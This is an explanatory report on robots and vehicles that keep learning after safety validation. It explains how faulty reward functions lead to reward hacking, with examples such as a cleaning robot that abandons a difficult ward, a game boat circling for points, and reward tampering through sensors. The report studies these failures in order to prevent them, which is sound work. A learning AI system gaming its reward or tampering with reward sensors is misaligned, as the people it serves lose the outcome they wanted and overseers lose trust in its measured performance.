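# Robots and vehicles that keep learning after safety validation: how reward faults can change their behaviour

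## What the robot learns from, and what safety validation shows

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a formula that scores each step of a machine's operation, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour to increase the total score. Most robots trained this way stop learning before they enter service. Some keep learning in service, which makes their safety tests harder to interpret, because a year later the machine may not behave as it did in the tests.

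In a hypothetical case, the maker of a hospital floor-cleaning robot checks before release that it stops for people, keeps to its speed limit, finds its charging dock and cleans every ward on the plan. The robot passes. In use, it keeps learning from a score that counts the floor area it cleans and subtracts points for bumping into things. It scores poorly in one ward, where the beds are close together and visitors step out without looking, and after some weeks it stops entering that ward. No component has failed and the robot has hit nobody, but the ward is dirty, and the test record showing that the robot cleans every ward is out of date.

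The scoring formula is the *reward function*. It is a measurable stand-in for the *intended objective*, which is what the hospital and the maker want (clean floors in every ward, and no harm to anyone). A *reward fault* is a difference between the two that can make worse behaviour score higher. *Reward hacking* is the resulting behaviour, in which the score goes up while the robot does its real job worse. The robot can do this without any cunning, by continuing to adjust its behaviour towards higher scores.

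### The learning loop

Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the process as a loop over discrete time steps. At step t the robot receives a description of its situation, the *state* sₜ. For the cleaner, this might include its position on the map, its battery level, nearby obstacles and the floors it has already cleaned. The robot then takes an *action* aₜ, such as turning or starting the brushes. One step later it receives a *reward* rₜ₊₁, a single number, and enters a new state sₜ₊₁. The reward and the new state depend on the old state and the action, and partly on chance.

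The *policy*, written π, is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each situation. In Barto's notation, π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, so a policy can be partly random. In many current robots, the policy is a neural network, and changing it means changing the network's numerical weights.

The learner does not go after the next reward alone. It tries to maximise the expected *discounted return*, the long-run total of rewards with later ones counting for less:

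Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward that arrives ten steps after the next one counts for about 35% of its full value when γ = 0.9, and about 90% when γ = 0.99. A high γ lets the robot cross a long corridor with nothing to clean in order to reach a large dirty hall. For the same reason, the robot can learn to avoid a doorway because of what usually happens after it goes through.

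Since the robot cannot observe future rewards, it keeps a *value estimate* V(s), its running guess at the return that will follow from state s. The simplest rule that Barto gives for correcting the guess is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that came next and α is a small step size. Suppose the estimate for a state is 10, the robot receives a reward of 1, and it arrives in a state with an estimate of 8. With γ = 0.9, what it found was worth 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, which is 1.8 less than expected. With α = 0.1 the estimate drops by a tenth of that shortfall, to 9.82. One such correction changes almost nothing, but a robot can make thousands of them in a shift. In the design that Barto describes as actor-critic, the policy moves along with the estimates: actions that lead to higher-valued states become more likely, and actions that lead to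 lower-valued ones less so.

The robot receives a reward only for the action it took, so it has to try other actions to find out whether they are better. This is called *exploration*, and it often involves taking a random action now and then. The designers write the scoring formula, and the robot learns its behaviour from that formula and whatever experience it gathers.

### When the policy changes, and who sees it first

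A *frozen policy* does not change after release. In a given state, it chooses each action with the same probability as it did during testing, and the maker can examine it for as long as it likes before customers use it. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, report that most humanoid robots run this way. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, list stratospheric balloons and tokamaks, a type of fusion reactor, among the systems whose controllers engineers trained at length and then froze. The same policy can still produce different results when wheels wear, sensors drift or a hospital moves its beds. Behdin and her co-authors want deployed systems to keep learning, and they argue that freezing only postpones the problem until performance drops and someone has to retrain the system.

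With a *batch update*, the maker trains a new policy away from the robot, often on data from a whole fleet, and then installs it. The robot's policy stays frozen between installations. An update can change the whole policy at once on every robot that receives it, but the maker chooses when to install it, and engineers can test it in simulation first. Frequent updates leave less time for that testing. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool that Behdin and colleagues describe, repeats its cycle of release, data collection and update every 1.5 to 2 hours. They treat this as online learning, but by the definition used here it is a very fast series of batch updates. A robot maker on the same schedule would have less than two hours to test each new policy, even though a faulty one could injure someone, which a bad code suggestion does not.

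*Online learning* changes the policy during operation, from the robot's own experience, usually a little at a time and with no release date to mark the change. Two robot cleaners of the same model can come to behave differently because one works among children and the other in a basement. Unless the maker adds a check, the first people who could notice a changed policy are those next to the robot, and they see only its movements. The ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers to passengers by online learning in 2021. Behdin and colleagues quote its engineers as admitting that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before the global roll-out, the engineers ran extensive experiments that switched between algorithms. Such trials are good evidence about the learning algorithm and the policies it produced while they ran, but they cannot cover the policies it produced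 afterwards.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an intermediate design, a humanoid with two loops. In the fast loop, over milliseconds to seconds, the robot acts without changing its policy. In the slow loop, over hours to months, accumulated experience produces a candidate update, which must pass a check before it takes effect. Such a robot could learn from its own experience and still leave time for inspection. For safety, having that time matters more than whether the computing happens in the robot or in a data centre.

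### What validation consists of

*Validation* means gathering evidence, before release, that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use, and it starts with the harm the system could cause. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and an accident as the harm that results when a hazard isn't controlled well enough. Pressurised gas in a canister is a hazard, and the canister bursting is an accident; stronger walls or a relief valve reduce the risk. In a hazard analysis, engineers search a design for hazards. For the cleaner, they would list the wet floor, the moving mass and the blocked fire door, as well as the uncleaned ward if somebody thought of it.

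A hazard analysis needs stated conditions of use, called the *operational design domain*. For the cleaner, these might be level indoor floors and lit corridors, with no stairs or operating theatres. The maker collects its evidence within those conditions. Simulation provides many cheap trials, while tests on a track or at the site provide fewer trials but with real friction and real sensors. A *safety case* is a structured argument, based on this evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, written when the United Nations rules for self-driving vehicles were still a draft, describes a file of claims, arguments and evidence, supported by simulation, track and real-world testing.

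The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Automatic floor treatment machines for commercial use* (2021) is a product standard for floor cleaners. Its figures cover speed in confined spaces, stopping and contact zones, and the placement of obstacles during docking. A robot that turned back at the door of the difficult ward could still do well on all of these.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) worked through most of the procedure for a simulated delivery vehicle in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their example is useful because the vehicle failed. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, passing several unsafe zones and one obstacle. A hazard study led to three requirements: the vehicle should arrive with energy left in at least 60% of missions, be in unsafe zones for no more than 20 time steps, and hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of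 missions. The reward function gave points for progress towards the goal and deducted 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

The developers ran 1,000 trials with everything placed at random. The vehicle arrived in 60.2% of them, averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and hit the obstacle in about 7.6%, which met all three requirements. A separate verification team, using a plan the developers could not see, got similar figures from 500 random trials. It also ran 250 trials that started the vehicle 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. In these, arrivals fell to 57.6% and the average in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps, so the vehicle failed two of the requirements. The paper recommends revising the training and test plans.

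Even the passing results warrant some caution. The 60.2% rate is 0.2 percentage points above the threshold, but the sampling error on 1,000 trials is about 1.5 points. The average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones does not show how many missions exceeded 20. The trials support only frequencies for one policy, in one simulator, with starting positions drawn in one particular way.

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes safety constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that a penalty merely encourages. The 10% limit on collisions is the second kind, but the 10-point deduction used in training is only the third, so nothing in the training enforced the limit. In the trials, this policy's collision rate was below 10%. If the policy changes, somebody has to measure the rate again.

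### Two ways to leave the tested envelope

The *tested envelope* is the range of situations and behaviours that the validation evidence covers. A robot can leave it by meeting a new situation, such as when the cleaner comes upon a flooded corridor or a type of bed that no trial included. Its policy has not changed since the maker tested it. A well-drawn operational design domain keeps the robot out of many such situations, and a monitor that compares sensor readings with earlier ones may detect some of the others.

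A robot can also leave the envelope by behaving in a new way in familiar surroundings. For example, an updated policy might turn the robot round at the door of the same ward, with the same beds, and a monitor for unfamiliar surroundings would correctly raise no alarm. The 2026 survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, which covers robots whose models turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements, warns that each update can degrade previously safe behaviour in ways that may stay invisible until something fails. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that could score very well despite having learned to drive everywhere in reverse, which might be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. That vehicle would still meet their three requirements.

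A robot with a frozen policy can leave the range covered by safety validation only by meeting new situations. If the robot keeps learning, changes in its behaviour can also take it outside that range, including into places and positions it never reached in testing. *Physical AI* (2026) therefore ties any safety claim to a specific policy, robot body and set of operating conditions. Operators are used to monitoring the conditions, but fewer have a way to notice that the policy no longer matches the one in the safety case.

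### Why a robot might avoid the ward

From the corridor, a robot that skips a ward gives no clue to the reason, and the remedy depends on the reason.

The reward may be wrong. If the score counts area cleaned but doesn't account for skipped wards, then skipping the slow ward is the correct solution to the problem the engineers set. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses a cleaning robot as its running example, describes this as an objective that leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

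A robot may also learn badly from a correct reward. Suppose the score does deduct heavily for an uncleaned ward, but a few early visits happen to go badly. The robot's value estimate for the doorway falls, and it then rarely returns to get the experience that would correct the estimate. Q-learning is a common algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Barto notes that its convergence proof requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which is impossible in a hospital. More experience of the ward would still help this robot.

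A hazardous trial during exploration is different again, because the reward and the learned policy can both be sound. Amodei and colleagues are happy for their robot to experiment with mopping strategies, but not to put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. The bad score arrives only after the damage. Brunke and colleagues therefore ask for safety while the robot is learning as well as from the finished policy. (Amodei and colleagues sort the causes a little differently: they group hazardous exploration with poor data, and add a category for objectives that are too expensive to check often.)

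The robot's reward record helps distinguish poor learning from a reward fault. A robot that has learned poorly collects less reward than it could, and further learning should improve both its reward and its cleaning. Under a reward fault, its reward rises while the ward gets dirtier.

The main subject here is the wrong reward, because better learning does not correct it. A simple mistake can produce one. Imrie and colleagues print a reward formula that subtracts a penalty already written as a negative number. Taken literally, the formula would give the vehicle ten points for hitting the obstacle. This is surely a notation error, since they call the term a penalty in the text, but the same error in the training code would be a reward fault.

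## Which robots and vehicles learn after release, and why

Several robot makers now use experience from real work to improve their machines, and report large gains. In the best-documented cases, robots send recordings of their attempts to central computers, which train a new policy and send it back. Some developers collect hundreds of attempts before they replace a policy. At least one sends new policies to its robots while they are working.

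Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers' own trials. It shows what learning after release can achieve, but reveals much less about how many machines in service keep learning.

### Robots that practise their jobs

The company Physical Intelligence builds *vision-language-action models*, which control a robot from images and verbal instructions. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes two-armed robots that practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes, using a method called RECAP. In each round, the robots attempt the task several hundred times and people label each attempt a success or a failure. A robot loses one point per time step and many more if the attempt fails, so quick successes score highest.

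A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Suppose it predicts 100 steps, and after the robot takes 10, the prediction falls to 80. The robot has made 20 steps' worth of progress in 10 steps. If the extra 10 steps of progress exceed a threshold set for the task, the method labels the actions as good. The policy trains on both good and bad actions with their labels, and engineers set it to produce good ones when the robot is in use. Sometimes an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake, and the method labels all these corrections as good. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but that is a strong assumption.

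On the espresso task and the harder laundry task, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging.

RECAP uses batch updates, which Amin and colleagues say they chose "out of convenience". They consider real-time learning a promising next step. They restart each round of training from the original pretrained model because this helped avoid drift over several rounds. But the accumulated data carry over, so a labelling mistake in the first round can still affect the second.

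Two of their results bear on testing. In box assembly, the success rate rose after each round, but the number of boxes per hour fell after the first round before doubling after the second. Someone checking only the success rate would have approved the first update without noticing that it slowed the robot. In T-shirt folding, the engineers tightened the definition of success to require the collar to be centred and face up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. If the definition of success were wrong, a similar amount of practice could teach the robot a bad habit just as thoroughly.

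The robot maker AgiBot has greatly shortened the cycle. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, connected 16 of its two-armed robots to a central learner and gave them eight tasks, including restocking grocery shelves, brewing tea and mixing cocktails. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 otherwise, and people could step in to correct a robot. Every 50 training steps, the learner sent its latest policy to the whole fleet, and each robot loaded it before its next attempt. In one eight-hour run, a newly published policy took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot.

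Wang and colleagues call this online learning. This report treats it as a rapid series of batch updates, but the distinction offers little reassurance because their published algorithm installs each update after training without testing it. The average score was 0.76 for a policy that had only imitated people, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on stored data, and 0.95 after four hours of learning from the working fleet. More than half of the improvement came before the fleet began learning. The 0.95 slightly overstates the fleet's performance, because the scoring on longer tasks gives half marks for steps done imperfectly or on a second try. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution.

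The infrastructure for this kind of learning can support more than one algorithm. *SOP* (2026), the system Wang and colleagues built on, links a robot fleet to a central learner and can run either RECAP or a method that imitates human corrections.

The largest fleet is in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools the experience of up to 96 robots. Operators reset the scene and label each attempt a success or a failure, but the learner does not maximise a reward. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end and searches for similar moments in successful attempts, including those by other robots. It then trains the policy to copy what the successful robots did, giving those moments extra weight. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 95 of 120 trials (79.2%) to 118 of 120 (98.3%). The researchers ran the trials on two robots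 that had contributed no training data, to guard against a policy that works only on the robots it learned from.

This method can still fail in much the same way as reward learning. If operators accept a phone packed with a scratched screen, the fleet will learn to copy the actions that scratched it. During training, robots on the same task may also be running different versions of the policy, so a claim that the fleet passed its test could be true of only some of them.

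### Factory lines, homes and policies with memories

AgiBot has also used reinforcement learning in a factory. In November 2025, *Agibot reinforcement learning in industrial robotics* (Payne, 2025) reported the company's claim that robots on a pilot line at the electronics manufacturer Longcheer could learn new skills within tens of minutes and then maintain their performance. The two companies plan to extend the system to more consumer electronics and to car parts, according to The Robot Report. AgiBot describes this as a step towards "self-evolving" industrial systems, but a trained robot retrains only when the product or its surroundings change (Ubergizmo, 2025). Its policy appears to be frozen between retraining sessions, which should make it much easier to test than the term "self-evolving" suggests.

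Data from customers can improve robots without reinforcement learning. Weave, a company working on laundry robots, gave Physical Intelligence its data to train a new model. Physical Intelligence reports that adding the data cut repeated missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load of laundry. The model learned in a batch by imitating examples.

Physical Intelligence is also working on faster methods. Its paper *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) concerns precise jobs, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw, where trial and error can teach a robot things that are hard to demonstrate. In October 2026, the company announced a test version of a service that lets customers upload data, adapt its models and use them on their own robots. The original developer may never have tested the resulting policy, so somebody needs to decide whether the developer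 or the customer is responsible for testing it.

A robot can also change its behaviour while its network weights stay the same. *VLRLA* (2026) uses *in-context reinforcement learning*, in which a record of earlier attempts and their results becomes part of the network's input. The robot can therefore act differently on its tenth attempt than on its first. The policy is technically still frozen, but its input now includes a history that the tests may not have covered. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues, also notes that a robot can store records and skills in memory without changing the model's parameters. Checking that the installed weights match the tested ones would miss this kind of change.

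### Fleet data does not make a car a learner

When people say that a fleet of cars learns from every mile, they usually mean that the cars collect data and a company learns from it. Tesla, for example, gathers recordings from customers' cars, trains its driving networks in data centres and sends out new software over the air. A car's driving policy changes only when the company installs a new version, so uploading a recording of a difficult junction does not by itself make the car better at driving through it.

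In a 2018 experiment, the British company Wayve used reinforcement learning to teach a car to follow a lane with a safety driver on board. The car earned reward for moving forward, and each run ended when the driver took over, so the policy that drove farthest without a correction earned the most reward. The car learned to follow the lane after a handful of runs. The driver's decisions to take over both protected the car and helped determine its reward. This arrangement was practical for a short trial, but a private car has no trained observer ready to correct every experiment.

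### The argument for never stopping

Most of these developers stop their machines from learning at some point, or let people decide when the machines learn. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information, and argue that deployed reinforcement learning should continue indefinitely. Their argument applies to what they call *measurable deployment*, in which the machine still receives a reward signal after release and its surroundings are too complex for it to find the best policy with the time, data and computing power available. They accept that a program that has completely solved checkers has no reason to keep learning.

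They give four reasons why a policy that was good at release may not stay good. The machine's own actions can change its surroundings, as when Lyft's matching system sends a driver across town and alters which matches are possible next. Other conditions also change, such as the season or the wear on the machine's joints. People may change what they want from the machine. The machine will also meet situations that never came up in training, including rare disasters it may wrongly treat as impossible.

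Wear is the strongest reason to let a robot keep learning after release. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement all day may need to keep learning, because its joints slowly degrade and its accuracy drifts. In Behdin and colleagues' simulation of a pendulum whose joint gets rustier, a fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

Behdin and colleagues' evidence from commercial systems is impressive but has little to do with robots. Cursor Tab, a code-completion tool, came to show 21% fewer suggestions, while users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Lyft's system added over $30 million a year in revenue and improved pickup times and the use of drivers' time. Neither case shows what happens when exploration can injure a bystander. For robots, they point out that friction, lighting and sensor delays differ between simulation and reality.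 These differences are a good reason to train on real machines, but they do not show that training should continue once the machines work well.

Behdin and colleagues also argue that a frozen policy is not the safer choice, because its decline and the human intervention needed to correct it both carry risks. They are right that a policy can become unsafe after testing well. But a policy that keeps learning has to be safer than the frozen one it replaces, and their four reasons do not show that it is. If a hospital decides that infection control matters more than floor area, a cleaning robot that keeps learning but is rewarded for area will go on maximising area until someone rewrites its reward function. Robots also should not have to experience rare disasters in order to learn about them.

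They recommend continuous monitoring, with a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves, and say the aim is "to make adaptation safer than stagnation". They also limit their position to cases where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and warn that a degraded sensor can corrupt the learning. This limit matters a lot for safety. The hospital cleaner from the earlier example receives plenty of reward, promptly and reliably, but the reward is wrong, so their argument gives no reason to let that robot keep learning.

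### Can batches do the same job?

A developer can also keep a machine up to date by retraining it from time to time and testing each new policy. Behdin and colleagues agree that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn, but they object that people usually decide when it happens and may choose a worse moment or direction than the machine would. They give the example of exploring other planets, a setting that people understand too poorly to manage the updates well. In a hospital, by contrast, people know a good deal about what can go wrong, and their control over the timing is a large part of what makes periodic retraining safe.

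RECAP shows that batch updates can produce substantial gains on physical robots. *Physical AI* notes that RECAP's cycle of collecting data and updating the policy leaves room for independent validation between updates. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, engineers validate candidate weights before releasing them, and activating the released weights on a robot is a separate step. A hospital could therefore receive a new policy but keep the old one running until its staff had watched the new one at work.

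It is harder to say how much this caution reduces performance. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, their rapidly updating system scored 0.95 and RECAP scored 0.85, but the two methods also learn in different ways, so these scores do not isolate the effect of update timing. The rise from 0.88 to 0.95 within their own system does not isolate it either, because the system received new data from the working fleet as well as frequent updates. A cleaner experiment would give the same learner the same new data and install the result once, at the end. If that policy did nearly as well, there would be little reason to send untested policies to working robots.

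Whether batch updates are enough also depends on how quickly conditions change. Joints wear over months and hospitals rearrange wards over weeks, so monthly or nightly updates could keep up with much of this change. A robot that steps onto a wet floor needs to respond within a fraction of a second, but conventional feedback control can often handle that without changing the policy, just as a thermostat responds to an open window without learning anything. Batch updates are least suitable for changes too fast for retraining but too large for a fixed controller.

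Gated batch updates seem the better default for most of the robots described here, because they give people a chance to catch a bad policy before it moves anything heavy. They take staff time and delay some improvements, and the tests can miss problems, as a success-rate test would have missed the slower box-folding robot.

### The X-15 and a controller that adapted in flight

Aircraft engineers had to deal with rapidly changing conditions long before modern reinforcement learning. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space in the 1960s. In a flight of about ten minutes, it went from air so thin that its tail surfaces had almost no effect to air so dense that the same tail movement could overstress the aircraft.

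Honeywell's MH-96 controller, which flew on the third X-15, dealt with this by adjusting its *gains* during flight. A gain sets how strongly the controller responds to an unwanted rotation. The MH-96 raised each gain until a small, rapid oscillation appeared in the control loop, a sign that the gain was about as high as the aircraft could tolerate. If the oscillation grew too large, the controller lowered the gain.

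On 15 November 1967, during that aircraft's 65th flight, an electrical disturbance affected the control system during the climb. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, appears to have misread an attitude display. The nose drifted far from the direction of flight, and the aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin in a steep dive but then began to oscillate violently in pitch. The controller was moving the tail surfaces as fast as they could go, and it did not reduce its gain enough as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up and Adams died. The accident board attributed the loss of control mainly to distraction, the misread display and possible vertigo, with the electrical disturbance adding to the pilot's workload.

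The X-15, sometimes cited as an early warning about machines that learn, is only partly comparable to reward learning. Its MH-96 controller adjusted a few gains by a rule that its engineers had fixed in advance. It had no reward total to maximise and did not explore other ways of flying, so the accident was not reward hacking.

The resemblance is that the controller also relied on a stand-in for what its engineers wanted. They wanted the strongest control the aircraft could safely take, but the controller could not measure that directly, so it used the size of an oscillation instead. This worked through many flights, then failed in a dive that ordinary operation had not prepared it for. The case is some evidence that continual adjustment does not by itself make a machine safer. Because the failure also had human and electrical causes, it is weak evidence about how often such adjustment goes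 wrong.

### Accidents and missing records

The developers' papers cannot show whether a machine in service has injured someone because it learned from a faulty reward. Amin and colleagues measure success and throughput, while Wang and colleagues measure task scores and the time each task takes. The survey of concepts and techniques recommends also reporting the number of safety incidents and the rate of human intervention. Without those figures, the reader cannot tell whether a robot that succeeds much more often also has more near misses.

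Even a detailed accident report might leave the cause unclear. If a robot strikes someone in a corridor, an investigator would need to know which policy it was running, when that policy last changed, and whether the earlier version would have done the same thing there. The reward record could also show whether the robot had been scoring higher for the dangerous movement. Suppose a cleaning robot learns to cut close to doorways because that saves time, and hits a nurse coming out of a room. From the outside, the accident looks just like a sensor failure. If the maker has kept only the latest policy, the investigator may never find out that the robot used to leave more room.

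## How a reward function comes to reward the wrong thing

If a cleaning robot learns to cut close to doorways, the likely reason is that its reward function measures how long the robot takes but not how much room it leaves for a nurse. Nobody chose to trade that room for speed. The engineers rewarded what they thought of and could measure, and the learning algorithm found the easiest way to score well.

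### Missing terms and wrong weights

The doorway robot's reward is missing a term. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that is rewarded for progress towards its destination but not for its passengers' comfort. Such a car may learn to accelerate and brake violently, because lurching does not reduce its reward. A learner will give up a great deal of anything its reward omits for a small gain in something the reward includes. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that maximising a reward with missing terms can make the true result arbitrarily bad, at least where each good brings diminishing returns and increasing it requires giving up more and more of the others.

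The term also needs a suitable weight. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the reward function barely penalised collision damage. According to Knox and colleagues, the car earned 1 point for each metre of progress and lost 2 points if it moved entirely onto the pavement. Collision damage, measured from 0 to 1, had a weight of 0.00002, so wrecking the car completely reduced the reward by as much as losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. A crash also ended the drive, so the car lost whatever it could have earned on the rest of the route. That loss was almost the whole deterrent, and it was very small in the last few metres.

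Weights go wrong partly because the reward terms come in different units. Nobody knows offhand how many metres of progress a scratched door is worth, let alone a broken leg. Knox and colleagues suggest converting every term to money, and were surprised at how many outcomes already have a price. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation put the value of a statistical life, which it uses to value small changes in the risk of death, at $11.6 million. Prices like this can be wrong too, but a hospital manager can dispute a price more easily than a weight of 0.00002.

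### Stand-ins and sensors

Some reward terms cause trouble because they measure something close to what the designers want, but not exactly that. Suppose a self-driving taxi earns reward for the fraction of the route it covers. A policy that always stops exactly halfway earns the same average reward, 0.5, as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the taxi that cancels.

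Straight-line distance to the goal is another popular stand-in, because a robot can compute it without a map. But it can reward the robot for moving towards a wall when the door is round the corner. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) cites drone experiments from 2026 in which no flight at 9 metres per second succeeded when the reward used straight-line distance, while 43.75% succeeded when it used distance along a path around the obstacles.

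The best-known case is a boat in a video game, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI's engineers trained a learner to steer the boat using the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. The learner found a lagoon where the boat could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the course, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The score was a fair measure of how well people raced because they were trying to race. Amodei and colleagues relate such cases to Goodhart's law, under which a measure can track success closely until someone optimises hard for the measure itself.

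They also warn of feedback loops, in which part of the objective reinforces itself. A hospital cleaning robot could have one if it earned points according to how dirty it expected each ward to be, and based that expectation on how much dirt it had recently picked up there. After a few missed visits, the robot would expect less dirt, the ward would be worth fewer points, and the robot would have even less reason to go back.

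A sensor can create a reward fault even when the formula is right. Suppose the cleaner loses points for every collision, but only its front bumper has contact switches. It then loses no points for backing into a bed, and if it keeps learning, it may start reversing more often. Sensor noise that doesn't depend on the robot's actions mostly slows learning, but an error that does depend on them is worse, because the robot can learn to produce it. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering, in which the learner interferes with the sensors or memory that supply its reward, as a special case of reward hacking.

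### Bonuses that a robot can collect again and again

Many tasks give a reward only at the end, and a system that starts by acting at random may never get there. Engineers therefore add *shaping* rewards, which are smaller rewards for steps that usually lead to success. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm did this for a simulated bicycle, giving it points for riding towards a goal. It learned to ride in circles, collecting points on each lap.

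Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might be minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see what a whole journey earns, add up the bonuses with the usual discounting. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel. The same thing happens at every later step, so after n steps only the two ends remain:

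γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the task ends, the designer sets the final potential to zero, which makes the first term zero. If the task never ends, γⁿ shrinks towards zero, and so does the first term as long as the potential stays bounded. Either way, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the robot started. The bonus is therefore the same for every policy and cannot make a worse policy score higher than a better one.

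Suppose the cleaner starts 5 metres from a ward, moves 1 metre per step, has γ = 0.9, and shuttles for ever between its starting point and a spot 1 metre closer. If it earned 1 point for each metre gained and lost nothing for going back, shuttling would earn 5.26 points, against 4.10 for going straight to the ward. With the potential-based bonus, the step forward earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4 and the step back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5, or −0.45 after discounting. The first round trip therefore earns 0.95. Discounting makes each later trip count for less, and endless shuttling adds up to exactly 5 points, the same as going straight to the ward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a loop can earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

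Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus for moves between states may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment or its rewards.

Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the original reward, even if that reward is faulty. If the original reward makes skipping the ward the best policy, skipping the ward will still be best after shaping.

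Potential-based shaping does not make an agent safe while it learns. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained software agents on small grid maps, some of which had a line of lava with a single gap. In 20 runs with a simple progress bonus, no agent learned the task, and nearly all ended up going in loops. Potential-based shaping stopped the bonus from rewarding loops, but early deaths increased when the potential used straight-line distance. With the wider of two fields of view, 53.3% of early training attempts ended in lava, compared with 22.5% without shaping.

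The rule that sets the final potential to zero causes this. Stepping into lava ends the attempt, so an agent halfway to the goal immediately earns a bonus of about 0.5 for doing it, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole attempt, the shaping rewards add up to the same total either way, so a fully trained agent gains nothing by dying. An agent early in training has not learned this yet and may step into the lava for the immediate bonus. These deaths are harmless in a grid world, but a robot learning on a ward would make its early mistakes among patients. Three of ten runs with a better distance measure also got stuck in loops on one map, and the researchers could not establish why.

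Later researchers tried to allow more kinds of bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts that Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee in 2012 to potentials that change over time. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into potential-based form, but Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion could change the best policy. Their own method shrinks the bonus to zero by the end of training. A robot that learns indefinitely has no end of training, so someone would have to choose when the bonus stops.

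### Nineteen papers on driving

Knox and colleagues examined how common such faults were in research on driving by reinforcement learning. Their sample of 19 papers, published between 2017 and 2020, included every paper they could find from the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. For ten of these they tried to reconstruct the reward function completely, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks, treating failure of any of the first four as a fault and failure of any of the others as a warning.

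| Check | What to look for | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for how the car drives instead of what it achieves, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | Shaping in 13 of 19 papers, and arguably in 2 more |
| Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse but that scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference point | The crash rate at which driving scores the same as staying parked | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
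| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No glaring cases, but one racing car kept needlessly to the middle of the track |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but carry no points | Comfort as an example, with no count |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Collision and repair costs as an example, with no count |
| Trial-and-error design | Developers who adjust the reward until the learner behaves well | All 8 papers whose researchers described their process |
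| Incomplete description | Missing details of the reward, discounting, time steps or stopping rules | 9 of the 10 papers studied closely |

The shaping rewards included points for overtaking and penalties for changing lanes. A lane-change penalty can discourage the car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving oddly. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used shaping, and none of the eight specified which rewards were the real objective and which were hints. The Wayve lane-following experiment was one of only four among the 19 that clearly used no shaping.

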